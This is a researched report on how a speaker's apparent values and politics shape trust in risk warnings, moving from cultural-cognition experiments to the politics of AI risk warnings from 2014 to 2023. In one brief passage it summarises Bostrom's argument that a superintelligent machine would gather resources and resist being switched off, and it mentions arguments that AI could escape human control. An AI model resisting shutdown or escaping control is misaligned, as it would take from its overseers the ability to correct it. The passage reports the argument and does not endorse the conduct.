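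Those are shifts of 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make it easier for a result to count as significant. Party mattered less than values did. Republicans and Democrats both averaged 2.66 without the information. With it, Republicans averaged 2.74 and Democrats 2.62, a difference small enough to be chance.

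*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, the version of the study published in a journal, reports no support for the idea that people warm to nanotechnology as they learn about it. Among those who already knew something about it, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the well-informed also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, and knowing about nanotechnology can't explain that. More probably, people who are relaxed about risk in general were more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

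The group added a messenger in the summer of 2007, in an experiment with about 1,600 people. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports it along with two related studies. Half the participants were in a first stage with no named speakers. Some of them read two short arguments, one for suspending the development of nanotechnology until scientists knew more about its risks, and one for continuing while the research was done. The proposal to suspend development has much the same form as later calls to pause AI.

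This first stage only partly repeated the earlier result. The arguments widened the gap between individualists and communitarians by 0.22 points on a six-point scale, but the gap between hierarchical and egalitarian participants grew by 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap between conservatives and liberals did not grow. Once the researchers controlled for other characteristics, including how much people feared environmental dangers in general, neither scale of values clearly predicted who would worry about nanotechnology.

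The other 800 or so participants read the same arguments under the names of fictional policy experts, whose photographs and book titles signalled their values. The effect was much larger. When an egalitarian expert called for a suspension and a hierarchical one defended development, the gap between egalitarian and hierarchical participants widened. When the experts swapped arguments, the gap reversed, and egalitarians viewed nanotechnology more favourably than hierarchical participants did. When participants were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the gap nearly disappeared. On the other scale, from individualist to communitarian, several pairings of experts and arguments had weaker effects.

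Kahan's group offered two explanations. Participants may have assumed that an expert with their values knew more than they could learn from a paragraph, which would be a sensible use of limited information. Or they may have taken the expert's view as a sign of what people like them believed and wanted to conform. The results were consistent with both explanations. Kahan and Rejeski also warned that such laboratory results needed testing in the field, with real experts and scientific data.

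### Swapping the experts on the HPV vaccine

The group used the same method on a subject that was already controversial, the HPV vaccine. HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, and in 2007 American states were arguing over whether to require the vaccine for schoolgirls. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008; published in a journal in 2010) asked 1,538 adults seven questions about the vaccine's risks and benefits and combined their answers into a four-point scale, on which higher scores meant more concern about risk.

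In April 2007, 254 participants answered without reading any arguments, and 252 first read one argument for universal vaccination and one against, both unsigned. In August, another 1,032 people read the same arguments under pictures of two fictional professors. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and another had supposedly written *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. All the pictures showed white men, so race and sex could not explain any difference between them.

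| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Unsigned arguments | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each expert takes the side his values suggest | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The experts swap sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The debate had widened the gap between the two groups, and swapping the experts brought it back to where it had been before anyone read an argument. Both groups were more worried about the vaccine than people who had read nothing, so the narrower gap did not mean they agreed it was safe.

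These scores are estimates from a statistical model. The model assigned everyone the same sensitivity to an expert's values, so it cannot show whether hierarchical individualists responded more than egalitarian communitarians did, and the symmetry of the swap comes partly from that assumption. Participants' values and their closeness to the experts together accounted for only 7% of the variation in concern. The unsigned and signed arguments also went to different people, four months apart, while the public dispute continued. The comparison between expected and swapped experts is more reliable because the researchers assigned those pairings at random within a single wave.

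### Who counts as an expert

In both of these experiments, participants knew an expert's values and had to judge a danger. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman reversed the procedure in a 2011 study. They showed about 1,500 Americans an imaginary scientist with excellent credentials, varied whether he called a risk high or low, and asked whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

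Left and right here mean egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists, not Democrats and Republicans. According to Pacific Standard, 87% of participants on the left accepted the scientist as an expert on global warming when he said the risk was high, but 47% did when he said it was low. On the right, 23% accepted him when he said the risk was high and 86% when he said it was low. The Journalist's Resource gives 88% instead of 87% for the left, and reports that the groups split 80% to 23% over a scientist who considered concealed handguns very dangerous.

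People who recognise expertise only in those who agree with them will come to believe that the experts are on their side, which helps explain how two groups can both claim to respect science and still disagree about what scientists think. But the result does not prove that anyone reasoned badly, since listeners who apply Bayes' rule also judge a speaker partly by how plausible the claim seems. The researchers measured only whether participants accepted the man as an expert, not whether he changed anyone's mind about the climate.

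Experiments have found little support for some of the stronger claims associated with cultural cognition. Most have not found that announcing that nearly all climate scientists agree drives the two sides further apart, which it should do if people credit only the scientists who suit them. Orchinik and colleagues found that higher levels of agreement among scientists raised average belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats, Republicans and independents. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample, whereas Kahan had argued that people who are good with numbers use the skill to defend their group's position, and so polarise more. The experiments with fictional experts are therefore better evidence that a speaker's apparent values matter than that information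 in general divides people.

### What open politics costs a scientist

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) used a language model to classify what 97,737 American academics posted on Twitter between 2016 and 2022 about abortion, climate policy, immigration, income redistribution and racial equality. About 44% of the academics took a side on at least one of these subjects, compared with 7% of ordinary American users.

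They then ran an experiment in which 1,704 Americans rated the credibility of five invented scientists from 0 to 10. The researchers varied each scientist's sex, field, seniority and university at random, and signalled the scientist's politics with a short Twitter biography and a real tweet. The table shows how much more or less credible respondents found each scientist with a political leaning than the neutral one.

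| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | little change | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | little change | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

On average, then, the neutral scientist was the most credible, although Democratic scientists lost almost no credibility with Democrats. Republicans rated the moderate Republican slightly more credible than the neutral scientist, but rated the strong Republican less credible. Willingness to read an article by the scientist followed much the same pattern, but it fell further than credibility did when the scientist seemed to support the other party. Democrats were 69% less willing to read the strong Republican than the neutral scientist, and Republicans were 30% less willing to read the strong Democrat.

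Alabrese and colleagues obtained nearly the same results from a second sample of 2,000 people. They also tried a simpler version on 135 journalists from several countries, 62% of whom were liberals. The journalists rated a strong Republican scientist 33% less credible than a neutral one and a strong Democrat 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could be due to chance. Conservative journalists rated the Democratic scientist less credible. Since journalists help decide which experts the public hears from, their reactions could matter more than their numbers suggest.

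The design does not establish that Democrats are harsher on opponents than Republicans are, because each political label came with its own tweet on its own subject. Respondents may have objected to what the strong Republican said as well as to the party he or she seemed to support. A cleaner test would attach different party labels to identical words. The ratings also measure trust in the scientist, so they cannot show how far respondents would have revised a belief about a danger after hearing the scientist warn of it.

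In a further task, all the scientists were economists. Republicans gave less credence to economists merely for sharing research with implications Republicans disliked, and less still when the economist also gave a left-leaning signal. Democrats trusted economists more for sharing research that suited Democratic views, unless the economist also gave a right-leaning signal. Scientists seem to know about the problem, since the 128 surveyed expected a larger penalty than the experiment had found.

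Organisations can also lose trust by taking a political side. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer Floyd Zhang told some of 4,260 Biden and Trump supporters about the endorsement and showed the others unrelated material about the journal. In results published in 2023, Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who did not, and were more than a third less likely to request its articles on how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked when offered them. Their trust in scientists in general fell too. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of either candidate. Zhang ran the experiment after the election, so it could not measure any effect on votes.

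In a more encouraging 2017 study, John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six messages from a fictional climate scientist. The mildest reported a scientific finding, and others described the dangers, discussed possible remedies or called for action. The other two backed specific policies, either limiting carbon dioxide from power plants or building more nuclear plants. The scientist's credibility stayed high in every version except the one about nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the six messages.

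### Why advocacy can be cheap and endorsement expensive

These apparently contradictory results concern different acts. Most listeners expect a climate scientist to call for limits on carbon dioxide, so doing so tells them little they had not already assumed. A journal that endorses a presidential candidate takes a side in a contest that covers many issues, which gives a reader who had thought of *Nature* as neutral a new reason to suspect bias, even in an article about vaccines. The nuclear exception fits this explanation reasonably well, because support for nuclear power was less predictable from a climate scientist. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that many people disliked nuclear power.

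The studies also used different comparisons. Kotcher's mildest message still came from a climate scientist talking about climate change, so anyone who distrusted such people would already have distrusted him. The experiment therefore measured any further loss of trust from advocacy by a scientist who was already speaking on a politically divisive subject. Alabrese and colleagues compared their political scientists with one who had shown no politics at all, so their experiment could show a much larger loss of trust.

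Finally, participants knew nothing about the fictional scientists except what the researchers told them, so each detail must have strongly affected their judgment. *Nature* had a reputation before Zhang's experiment, but people who never read it probably knew little about it. By contrast, someone who has followed a technology executive for ten years already has an opinion of them, and one more donation or endorsement may barely change it. Experiments with fictional scientists may therefore overstate the effect of a single political act by a well-known person and miss the effect of a reputation built up over years. No experiment has compared these explanations directly, so they remain informed guesses.

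### Messengers who surprise their own side

If shared values increase trust, people should be most easily persuaded of an unwelcome claim by someone from their own side. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested this in a survey experiment published in 2018. They showed American adults misleading claims about climate change, then a correction from a Republican politician, a Democratic politician or a climate scientist with no stated party. The Republican corrections were the most effective overall, but a wide partisan gap remained.

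A Republican who affirms climate science has two advantages with Republicans. He belongs to their party, and he is saying something that could lose him support in it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these advantages. Another experiment could do so by comparing him with a Republican whose message was equally welcome or unwelcome but carried no risk to his career. If the risk is what persuades people, a Republican who will gain from giving the warning should be less persuasive.

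Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested the idea in the field with a month-long campaign of online video advertisements aimed at Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers, who included a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist, were people conservatives might see as their own. The researchers reported in 2021, from a sample of 1,600 people, that the campaign had increased by several percentage points Republicans' acceptance that climate change was happening, caused by humans and harmful.

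That is a large effect for advertisements that people see while doing something else, and it is better evidence of what happens outside the laboratory than any of the survey experiments. It is weaker evidence about messengers, because the researchers did not run the same scripts with Democratic speakers. Nobody knows how much of the change was due to the general and how much to what he said. The campaign also ran for only a month, so it does not show how long the change would last once opponents began to respond.

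Kahan's group had already warned against deliberately recruiting surprising messengers, using an example from the HPV vaccine dispute. In 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered schoolgirls to have the vaccine, and observers expected the order to soften conservative opposition elsewhere. Then it emerged that Merck, the vaccine's maker, had contributed to his re-election campaign. The legislature overturned the order amid the uproar, and Perry did not veto the repeal.

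Perry had seemed to be defying his own supporters, but he turned out to have taken money from a company that would profit from the order. The contribution made his support much weaker evidence for the vaccine, though it didn't make the vaccine less effective. Kahan and colleagues therefore preferred to encourage sincere advocates with different outlooks to join both sides of a debate, rather than to stage a swap. Their figures suggest that this would help less. When the two experts were equally close to the reader's values, the gap on the vaccine was 0.50 points, compared with 0.83 for the expected line-up and 0.16 for the swapped one.

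### Arguments that work despite the leader

The strongest evidence that a warning's content matters, and not just who gives it, comes from an experiment that Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand published in 2023. Messages with arguments and evidence worked equally well on partisans who knew that their leader disagreed. The 4,531 participants each considered several issues, giving more than 22,000 responses. Because the experiment covered 24 issues, an odd choice of topic is much less likely to explain its result than it would be in a test of one issue.

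In these experiments, learning where Trump or Biden stood also changed his supporters' views, often by more than the arguments did, and the two effects added together. To use invented numbers, if an argument raised support for a policy by 5 points and a leader's opposition lowered it by 8, someone who encountered both would end up 3 points less supportive. An observer might conclude that the argument had failed, but without it support would have fallen by 8 points.

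The result may not fully apply to warnings about technology. The leader in the experiment was a third party who disagreed with the argument, and participants had no particular reason to think that its author was dishonest. A listener who distrusts the person making an argument may doubt the facts in it, as happened when DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that a chatbot was biased against their party. The messages were also about policies, which people can judge partly by their own preferences. People have to rely more on someone else's word to judge a claim that an untested technology could kill large numbers of people.

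### Learning about a claim and its source together

Most of these experiments treat the speaker's credibility as fixed before the speaker says anything. Orchinik and colleagues instead measured how credibility changes as people imagine five levels of agreement among climate scientists, from 50% to 99%.

Among the 847 people who received no other information, each additional percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief that humans were changing the climate by about a quarter of a point. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who accepted the claim by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Both inferences are reasonable, since scientists may agree because they are good at finding the truth or because they share a bias. People's initial beliefs differed greatly by party, but their reactions differed only modestly. Changes in what people thought of the scientists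 explained more of the variation in reactions than age, sex, education, income, party and general trust in university scientists combined.

The researchers estimated that about 45% of the effect of agreement on belief worked through these opinions of the scientists, mainly of their skill. In two other samples the estimates were 40% and 9%, so the size of this share is very uncertain. All the levels of agreement were hypothetical, and people who see five of them in a row may respond more consistently than they would to the news.

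The study also tested two possible remedies. One group first read a paragraph on the long history of climate science, and another read one about the institutional checks on bias in the field. Reading the history raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points out of 100, on top of the effect of agreement. Reading about the checks on bias had a smaller and less certain effect. Neither paragraph made the scientists seem less biased. So it may be easier to convince doubters that a group of experts is competent than that it is impartial, which is discouraging for anyone who is doubted because of their politics.

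### The party split in trust in scientists

People enter these experiments with some existing level of trust in scientists, and in America the partisan gap in that trust has reversed. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) shows that overall trust in scientists has stayed high for half a century compared with trust in other institutions. But Republicans trusted scientists somewhat more than Democrats did fifty years ago, and Democrats now trust them substantially more than Republicans do.

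Differences in who belongs to each party explain much of the partisan gap in trust in scientists. Women, Black Americans, rural and religious people, those without a degree and the working class have trusted scientists less than others throughout the period. Some of these groups, especially religious people and those with less education, moved between the parties and remained distrustful. Average trust within a party can therefore fall without any member changing their mind. Accounts of how a particular scientist or politician turned Republicans against science will overstate that person's influence if they ignore this.

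Party membership shifts too slowly, however, to explain sudden changes. In Pew Research Center surveys, 91% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, near the start of the pandemic. By October 2024 the figures were 88% and 66%. The gap grew from 6 points to 22 in under five years, which must have come largely from people changing their opinion. Disputes over lockdowns, masks and vaccines are the most likely causes.

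Even so, about two-thirds of Republicans still expressed confidence in scientists. Schulman and colleagues found that Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' trust and so imagined a partisan divide more than twice its real size. A Democratic scientist who shares that impression might decide that Republicans are not worth addressing and speak only to people who already agree. Republicans would then see scientists mainly as allies of the other party, which could help widen the real divide.

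### How much rests on single studies

The best-supported finding is that people put more trust in speakers who appear to share their politics or values. Several research groups found this using different subjects and methods. Swapping the experts nearly closed the gap on the HPV vaccine and reversed the two sides' positions on nanotechnology, but the same group ran both experiments with almost the same fictional experts. Alabrese and colleagues repeated their own main result, and Orchinik and colleagues found the link between agreement and perceived skill in three samples. Among the studies described here, only Zhang tested a journal's endorsement, only Kotcher's group found the penalty for supporting nuclear power, and only Goldberg's group ran a field campaign. The evidence that explaining the history of a science helps also comes from one experiment.

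| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues, nanotechnology | About 1,850 | Balanced information or none | Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians each moved 0.16 points, in opposite directions |
| Kahan and Rejeski, nanotechnology experts | About 1,600 | Arguments alone or from experts with visible values | Swapping the experts reversed the positions of egalitarian and hierarchical participants |
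| Kahan and colleagues, HPV vaccine | 1,538 | The same, for vaccination | Gap of 0.83 points with expected experts and 0.16 with swapped ones |
| Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman | About 1,500 | A scientist's position on a danger | Participants mostly recognised expertise in those who agreed with them |
| Kotcher and colleagues | 1,235 | A climate scientist's advocacy | Credibility fell only for support of nuclear power |
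| Zhang | 4,260 | News of *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden | Trump supporters trusted *Nature* and scientists less |
| Alabrese and colleagues | 1,704, then 2,000 | A scientist's apparent party | Credibility fell by 7% to 39% compared with a neutral scientist |
| Benegal and Scruggs | American adults online | The party of the person correcting a climate claim | Republican corrections worked best |
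| Goldberg and colleagues | 1,600 | Advertisements with speakers chosen for conservatives | Republicans' acceptance of climate science rose by several points |
| Tappin, Berinsky and Rand | 4,531 | Arguments and the party leader's position | Leaders' opposition did not weaken the arguments |
| Orchinik and colleagues | 2,545 | Agreement among scientists, and background on the field | Agreement raised belief, perceived skill and perceived bias |

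## Warnings about AI before the parties took an interest, 2014 to 2022

The experiments with fictional experts gave each speaker a visible political identity, but the first famous people to warn of AI risk had none that the public recognised. From 2014 to 2017 their critics mostly called the warnings far-fetched or bad for research, and seldom mentioned party. The community that had developed the arguments leaned heavily to the left, but few Americans had heard of it. Meanwhile, state legislators were passing their first AI laws, often with votes from both parties.

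### Hawking, Musk and Gates

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine far more capable than people could be very hard to control, because almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to resist being switched off. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in January 2015 that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned, and he later recommended Bostrom's book.

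None of the three was an AI researcher, so a sceptic could easily question their expertise, but would have found much less to criticise in their politics. Musk had given money to politicians of both parties, and would not become one of the Republicans' largest donors until years later. Blum's *The people calling Elon Musk a Luddite are trolling the future* introduced him as the man who wanted to settle Mars, landed rockets upright and ran the biggest electric car company in the world.

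Blum was defending Musk against the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that gives an annual Luddite Award for opposition to new technology. The name refers to English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. ITIF's ten nominees for 2015 included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. ITIF named Musk and Hawking, and Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) also listed Gates. The "alarmists" won with 27% of a public vote.

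In ITIF's award announcement (2016), its president, Robert Atkinson, dismissed the warnings as "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" that would frighten policymakers and the public and so reduce support for AI research. He did not accuse anyone of serving a political party. The other nominees had no common politics, and included California's governor, for vetoing radio chips in driving licences, and Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* pointed out that the year before Musk won, the award had gone to states that stopped his company, Tesla, from selling cars directly to customers.

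Atkinson thought it ironic that Musk should say such things, since hardly anyone invested more in advancing AI. That investment could also have been a reason to trust Musk more, because fear of AI might cost him money. But he helped found OpenAI in December 2015, with the stated aim of developing AI for everyone's benefit, and a cynic could say that his warnings advertised his own laboratory.

Politicians in both parties were sceptical. In 2016 Barack Obama told the magazine *Wired* that he had advised his national security staff not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hostile hackers. In July 2017 Musk asked a meeting of state governors to regulate AI before a disaster forced them to. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Ducey was making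 a conventional Republican objection to regulation rather than criticising Musk.

Later that month Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live broadcast that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Musk had resigned from two of President Trump's advisory councils the month before, over Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, but neither man brought this into the argument. They were arguing about who understood the technology, whereas later attacks on people who warned of AI risk more often concerned their trustworthiness.

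This evidence is all about a few prominent people. Nobody seems to have tested at the time whether Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to a warning from Musk or Hawking.

### The politics of effective altruists

Much of the early work on AI risk came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Some give to charities that fight malaria, while others think preventing an AI catastrophe matters most. Sleegers and Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, reported on 3,567 people who completed the movement's own survey. About 77% placed themselves on the left or centre left, and 2.9% on the right or centre right.

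Readers disagreed about the reason. One thought such a lopsided result would count as evidence of discrimination if it concerned race or sex, and that the movement was at least failing to recruit and keep conservatives. Another thought the survey was picking up educated city-dwellers, for whom "left" is a sign of belonging and whose views are closer to those of moderate politicians in both parties. Moss suggested that conservatives might not have heard of the movement, since about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had.

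These figures are only a rough guide to the politics of AI risk researchers, because they cover the whole movement, including members outside the United States and people who work on poverty or animal welfare. Nothing in the case for AI risk obviously requires left-wing values. Another reader observed that human extinction would destroy one's own family and nation too, and that religious conservatives might well be more suspicious than average of AI and large technology companies.

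The movement's leanings could affect how people received a warning only if people knew about those leanings, and very few did. According to *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, about 16% of American adults in October 2023 would have said they had heard of effective altruism. The estimate fell to 3% after checks on whether they knew what it was, and to about 1% with stricter checks.

### Peter Thiel's change of mind

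Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of the first large donors to AI risk research, also backed Republicans. He gave $2.6 million to a committee supporting Ron Paul's campaign for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Donor profile Peter Thiel*. He also financed the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky developed many of the arguments that an advanced AI could escape human control. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 in total contributions from the Thiel Foundation. Thiel also spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*.

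Peter Thiel explained his disenchantment with Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute in a talk to the Oxford Union, a student debating society, which the blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes. He said that when he got involved, around 2003, people at the institute wanted to build AI quickly while taking some care. By 2015 they no longer seemed to be pushing for it, and he felt they had moved from "transhumanism", the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, to something Luddite. He saw this confirmed in April 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote in an essay that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making AI safe and should try to die with slightly more dignity.

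Thiel's criticism later became religious. In a lecture in September 2025 he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, according to recordings described in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel thinks the Antichrist is someone like this AI doomer*. *EA as Antichrist* quotes an interviewer's summary of the reasoning, which is that everyone worries about Armageddon from nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI, but too few people worry about the single world government that might arise to prevent it. On this view, Yudkowsky's proposed remedy makes him dangerous whether or not he is right about AI.

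Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, accepts that Thiel may sincerely believe his theory but notes how well it suits him. Thiel co-founded the data company Palantir, which benefits from light regulation. He also backed Donald Trump and paid for much of J. D. Vance's Senate campaign. Listeners can therefore discount his warning about regulators for the same reasons others discount executives' warnings about AI.

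The break's effect on the community's reputation is hard to judge because nobody seems to have polled people about it. The break deprived AI risk researchers of one of their few well-known connections to Republican politics. Losing Thiel's money mattered less, since MIRI has received nearly $16 million from Open Philanthropy, about ten times as much as from him. Open Philanthropy's main funder is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. A critic looking for partisan money behind AI risk research would therefore find more on the Democratic side.

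### Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

By 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the most famous effective altruist and seemed to be a committed Democrat. A CBS News review of official records found that he had made about $40 million in political donations in the 2022 election cycle, mainly to Democrats. That included $6 million to the main outside group supporting House Democrats.

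The public record of Sam Bankman-Fried's political donations was misleading, by his own account. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, he told an interviewer that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but through channels that did not disclose donors, because reporters were "all super liberal" and he didn't want that fight (reported in Fortune, 2022). Prosecutors later alleged that he had also used two colleagues as straw donors, one of whom publicly aligned himself with conservatives. Fortune (2023) put these alleged donations at more than 300, worth tens of millions of dollars. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Bankman-Fried, political money and the crash of FTX* counted over $89 million in political money connected with the company since 2019. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven charges over the collapse, but prosecutors dropped plans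 for a second trial, so no jury decided the campaign finance allegations against him.

Little of this money seems to have been related to AI. FTX wanted favourable rules for cryptocurrency, and InfluenceWatch, citing NBC News, says that Bankman-Fried spent at least $20 million on Democratic candidates who prioritised preparing for pandemics. His connection with AI risk was through grants and investments instead. His trading firm, Alameda Research, gave MIRI $132,226, his foundation supported AI safety projects, and FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

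The collapse of FTX hurt the movement most among its own members. *FTX community response survey results* (Moss and Sleegers) reports a survey of 1,312 effective altruists in December 2022. Their satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. Some 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate with it, but only 25% had new concerns about its principles. People who prioritised long-term dangers such as AI risk were less troubled than those who prioritised global poverty and mental health. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) found that average satisfaction was 6.77 about a year after the collapse, down from 6.99 just after it.

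Outsiders hardly noticed effective altruism's connection to FTX, at least at first. People inside the movement compiled the evidence in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, published in June 2023. Of 233 students who had come across effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it. Neither question was about their opinion of the movement, so the answers may not show whether some now thought worse of it. In surveys of the general public, only about 1% of those who knew of effective altruism mentioned FTX. The few who knew of both had a lower opinion of the movement, though the estimate was very uncertain.

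The compilers had heard that people who worked in policy were unusually alarmed by the scandal, but they had no survey of them. This is a serious gap because about one in three members of Congress had received donations from FTX's leaders, so politicians had much more reason than students to remember the name. The published results also do not compare Democrats with Republicans, so they cannot show whether Bankman-Fried's donations made the movement look partisan.

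### How state legislators handled AI

The best evidence on how politicians approached AI in these years comes from a survey that Jacobson and colleagues emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. The 129 who responded, about 2%, came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California took part.

Of the legislators surveyed, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would not be too difficult to address, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose major concern. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so any gap between them has a margin of error of roughly 18 points, and the survey could easily have missed a moderate disagreement.

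Democrats and Republicans differed widely on some questions. Formal government regulation was favoured by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. Democrats were also far more likely to think that the risks outweighed the benefits for police use of AI (51% to 18%) and military use of autonomous weapons (65% to 29%).

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan split over a new issue: how advocates define the problem, what policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. Outcomes differed among their four case studies.

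| Case | What legislators debated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | Telling job applicants that AI would review their video interviews; later, reporting applicants' race | Bipartisan in 2019, some Republican opposition in 2021 |
| Colorado, 2021 | Testing insurers' use of AI for unfair discrimination | Party-line vote |
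| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition in schools and policing | Bipartisan |

Race was the clearest trigger of opposition. The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents disputed whether racial bias was a problem at all. The opposition disappeared after the bill's Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the one for openness. The 2021 Illinois measure only asked some employers to report data and had no means of enforcement, but a few Republicans still voted against it. Policy area also mattered. Supporters of the facial recognition bill combined policing with education, which made it harder for legislators to treat the bill as another fight about crime.

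The two Colorado bills provide the main evidence on whether it matters who gives the warning. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the insurance bill, while ten insurance associations and their allies opposed it or asked for major changes. No academics testified. In 2022, six academics testified on facial recognition, all in favour of restrictions, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one. This is consistent with the survey, in which legislators from both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social implications.

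But the bills differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show that the academics were decisive. Insurers were well organised and united, whereas only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, one of them from Clearview AI, a young company with little experience of lobbying. Racial discrimination dominated the insurance debate but was only one of several concerns in the facial recognition debate. Advocates associated with one side also do not always drive the other away. In Idaho, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, described how an algorithm had affected people's Medicaid benefits, which interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill.

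Republicans in the survey also ranked private companies, as a group to listen to, one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. In 2022, Republicans might therefore have given the head of an AI company a friendlier hearing than Democrats would have, which complicates the expectation that technology executives will provoke partisan opposition.

Voting records suggest that the parties were already starting to separate. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 individual votes in 32 roll calls from 2019 to 2022. Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to support bills that protected consumers from AI, but there was no clear divide over bills meant mainly to promote economic development. Their data include failed bills, which the four case studies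 leave out. Legislators in both studies were dealing with matters such as hiring, insurance and policing, so a Republican's vote against new duties for insurers was not a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

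## The open letters of 2023 and the dispute over the signatories' motives

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By the end of May, tens of thousands of people had signed public warnings about AI, including the heads of three frontier labs and the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Critics immediately questioned the signatories' motives. Some suspected a dangerous ideology, others a desire for commercial advantage, and others a wish for political control.

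### Two letters and a resignation

The first warning was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale dangers from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It raised the prospect of "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, alongside other harms such as machines flooding the news with propaganda and taking people's jobs.

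Prominent signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Andrew Yang, who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, signed too, as did the president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. A few early ones were fake. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, pranksters added China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, who opposed the letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

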